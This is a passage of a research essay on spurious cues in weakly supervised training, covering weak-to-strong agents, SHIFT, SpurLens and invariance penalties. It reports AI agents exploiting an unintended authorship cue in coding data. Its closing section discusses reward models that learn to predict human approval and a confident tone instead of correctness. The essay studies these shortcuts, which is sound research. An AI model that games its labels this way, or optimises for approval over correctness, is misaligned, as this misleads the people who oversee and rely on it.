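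*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports a far larger recovery. The task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel for five days found a method that recovered 0.97. That method also worked on mathematics and coding data. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on a production model, however, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

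The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score based on the correct labels. Nobody could compute that score for a task whose correct answers are unknown. The result shows that good methods exist, but not that people could find them without correct labels.

The agents also found cues that none of the researchers had predicted. In the coding data, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups were more often correct. The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts by using solutions from many models and balancing right and wrong answers at every difficulty level. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data even passed tests on data from a different distribution, as one would expect when the cues stay the same across distributions. But once the agents had found the authorship cue, the researchers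 could recognise it, since it takes no great skill to see that authorship isn't what makes a program correct.

### Judging features inside a network

Interpretability tools may help people notice such cues. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. People can often tell what such a feature responds to. In the paper's method, SHIFT, a person looks at the features that most affect a classifier's answers and picks out the irrelevant ones, which are then switched off.

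They tested it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, just as colour goes with size in the box example. The classifier used 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant after looking at the texts that activated each one most. In the test data, each profession had equal numbers of men and women. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a figure near 50 in the gender column means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender.

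| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Irrelevant features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Human judgement removed almost all of the dependence on a perfectly correlated cue without any new labels, which no invariance penalty could have done with these data. But the researchers had planted the cue themselves, so the test doesn't show that people would have noticed an unfamiliar one. They could also judge biographies well themselves, so the task wasn't beyond their competence.

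The cue may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Deleting words works only for someone who already knows about the cue, whereas inspecting features might reveal a new one. The critique calls for tests on harder distinctions, such as between doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to them. A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes unwanted directions during fine-tuning. The critique counts work by Casademunt and colleagues (2025) among the promising follow-ups to SHIFT, but considers their settings still fairly artificial.

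*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a cue that was new to the researchers. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, one internal feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers easily recognised this difference as irrelevant once they saw it. However, finding it did not require a sparse autoencoder, because the words and symbols that an ordinary classifier responded to most gave the same clue.

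The same study also used a language model, OpenAI's o1, as the judge. For each of three tasks, o1 read descriptions of eight features and ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top feature instead of all eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the account of the third task is inconsistent. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and o1 correctly ranked a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" first. That feature had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English data but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The description was right about the topic but omitted the feature's dependence on the language, a kind of fault that a judge can't detect from the description alone.

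Automated versions of SHIFT provide little further evidence about judging cues. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model filtered the candidate features, and scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) omits the language-model judge because of its cost and possible biases, and instead selects features with a classifier trained to detect the known cue. It therefore measures how cleanly a cue can be removed but no longer tests recognition of the cue.

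### When a language model proposes the cues

Language models can also suggest cues directly. GPT-4o filled in relevance masks for Masked IRL, and Gemini chose the attributes for Crome. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to look for the cues that image-reading language models rely on.

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a given object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and then filters its list.
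2. An object detector ranks pictures by how clearly each cue appears in them.
3. The model under test says whether it sees the main object in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pictures.
4. The cue with the largest difference counts as the strongest.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. In pictures without the object, the model wrongly detected it 11.2% of the time with the cue and 1.4% without.

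People only checked whether the detector was right that a cue was in a picture, and they agreed with it 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. They did not decide whether the cue was irrelevant, so the study can't show how well people review a machine's proposals.

Hosseini and colleagues found that other language models, such as Gemini, proposed largely the same cues. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally be a sign that the models share blind spots. If two models each miss 20% of the cues, both will miss the same cue only 4% of the time when their omissions are independent, but 20% of the time when their omissions are identical. A human reviewer can't make up for this, because reviewing a list removes bad suggestions without adding missing ones. A reviewer who shares a model's misconceptions will also let some bad suggestions through.

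A proposer with the same blind spots as its reviewer is still somewhat useful. It can write 32 suggestions for every class, which would tire a person, and the test on real pictures measures each cue's effect without relying on GPT-4's or a person's judgment of it. But the test can't reveal a cue that never reaches the list. The filter deliberately removes some candidates, such as sunlight, because the detector would struggle to find them. Blur and traces of race in an X-ray would probably never be suggested.

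Knowing the cue is also not enough to remove a model's reliance on it. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in the prompt, the recognition gap widened from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL and narrowed from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama-3.2, though Qwen2-VL did report fewer objects that weren't there. The gap also appeared in simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output, before any language processing, so information about the cue has to enter training, as it does with a mask or an altered picture.

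### Whether invariance penalties escape the limit

An invariance penalty doesn't require anyone to name or recognise a cue. This makes it attractive for tasks that people can't judge, but no published experiment appears to have tested one with labels from supervisors who lacked the competence to judge the task.

An invariance penalty could help on tasks beyond people's competence, because labels don't have to come from human judgement. A patient's later history can settle a diagnosis, and running a program can show whether it works. In medical imaging, the link between race and a disease may differ among hospitals that serve different populations. If later outcomes supplied correct labels at several such hospitals, the penalty would discourage a classifier from using race, even though radiologists can't see race in the images.

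But the hospitals may all share a bias, which the penalty would preserve. For example, doctors everywhere may overlook a disease more often in the same group of patients. Gichoya and colleagues also found traces of race in almost every part of the X-rays they examined. If a network represents these traces along many separate dimensions, a handful of hospitals would be too few by Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold.

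Wrong labels can do more damage when their number varies between environments. Suppose people rate answers that they can only partly check. Let q be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one, with no correlation between the two. On easy questions people's label equals q. On hard questions they go by tone, so the label equals t. Hard questions make up a share h of the data: 20% in environment 1 and 60% in environment 2. For the predictor u·q + v·t, the gradient in IRMv1 is zero when

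u² + v² = u(1 − h) + v·h

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives u = v, and the only nonzero solution is u = v = 0.5. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments gives 0.6·q + 0.4·t. A strong penalty therefore raises the weight on tone from 0.4 to 0.5, so a confident tone counts as much as correctness. The labels follow correctness less closely in the second environment, so the penalty treats the intended feature as unstable too.

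Using only the easy questions would solve this problem, since every label would then equal q. But the reward model would still have to work on the hard questions, and the sceptic can object that it may have learned to predict approval instead of good behaviour. Marks and colleagues mention the worry that, on tasks people can judge, good behaviour and behaviour that earns approval predict the training labels equally well. If the two never differ on easy questions, approval is a constant cue, which the penalty cannot exclude. A person can state that approval isn't the goal, but a reward model can use that statement only if something in its inputs or internal features distinguishes approval from good behaviour.
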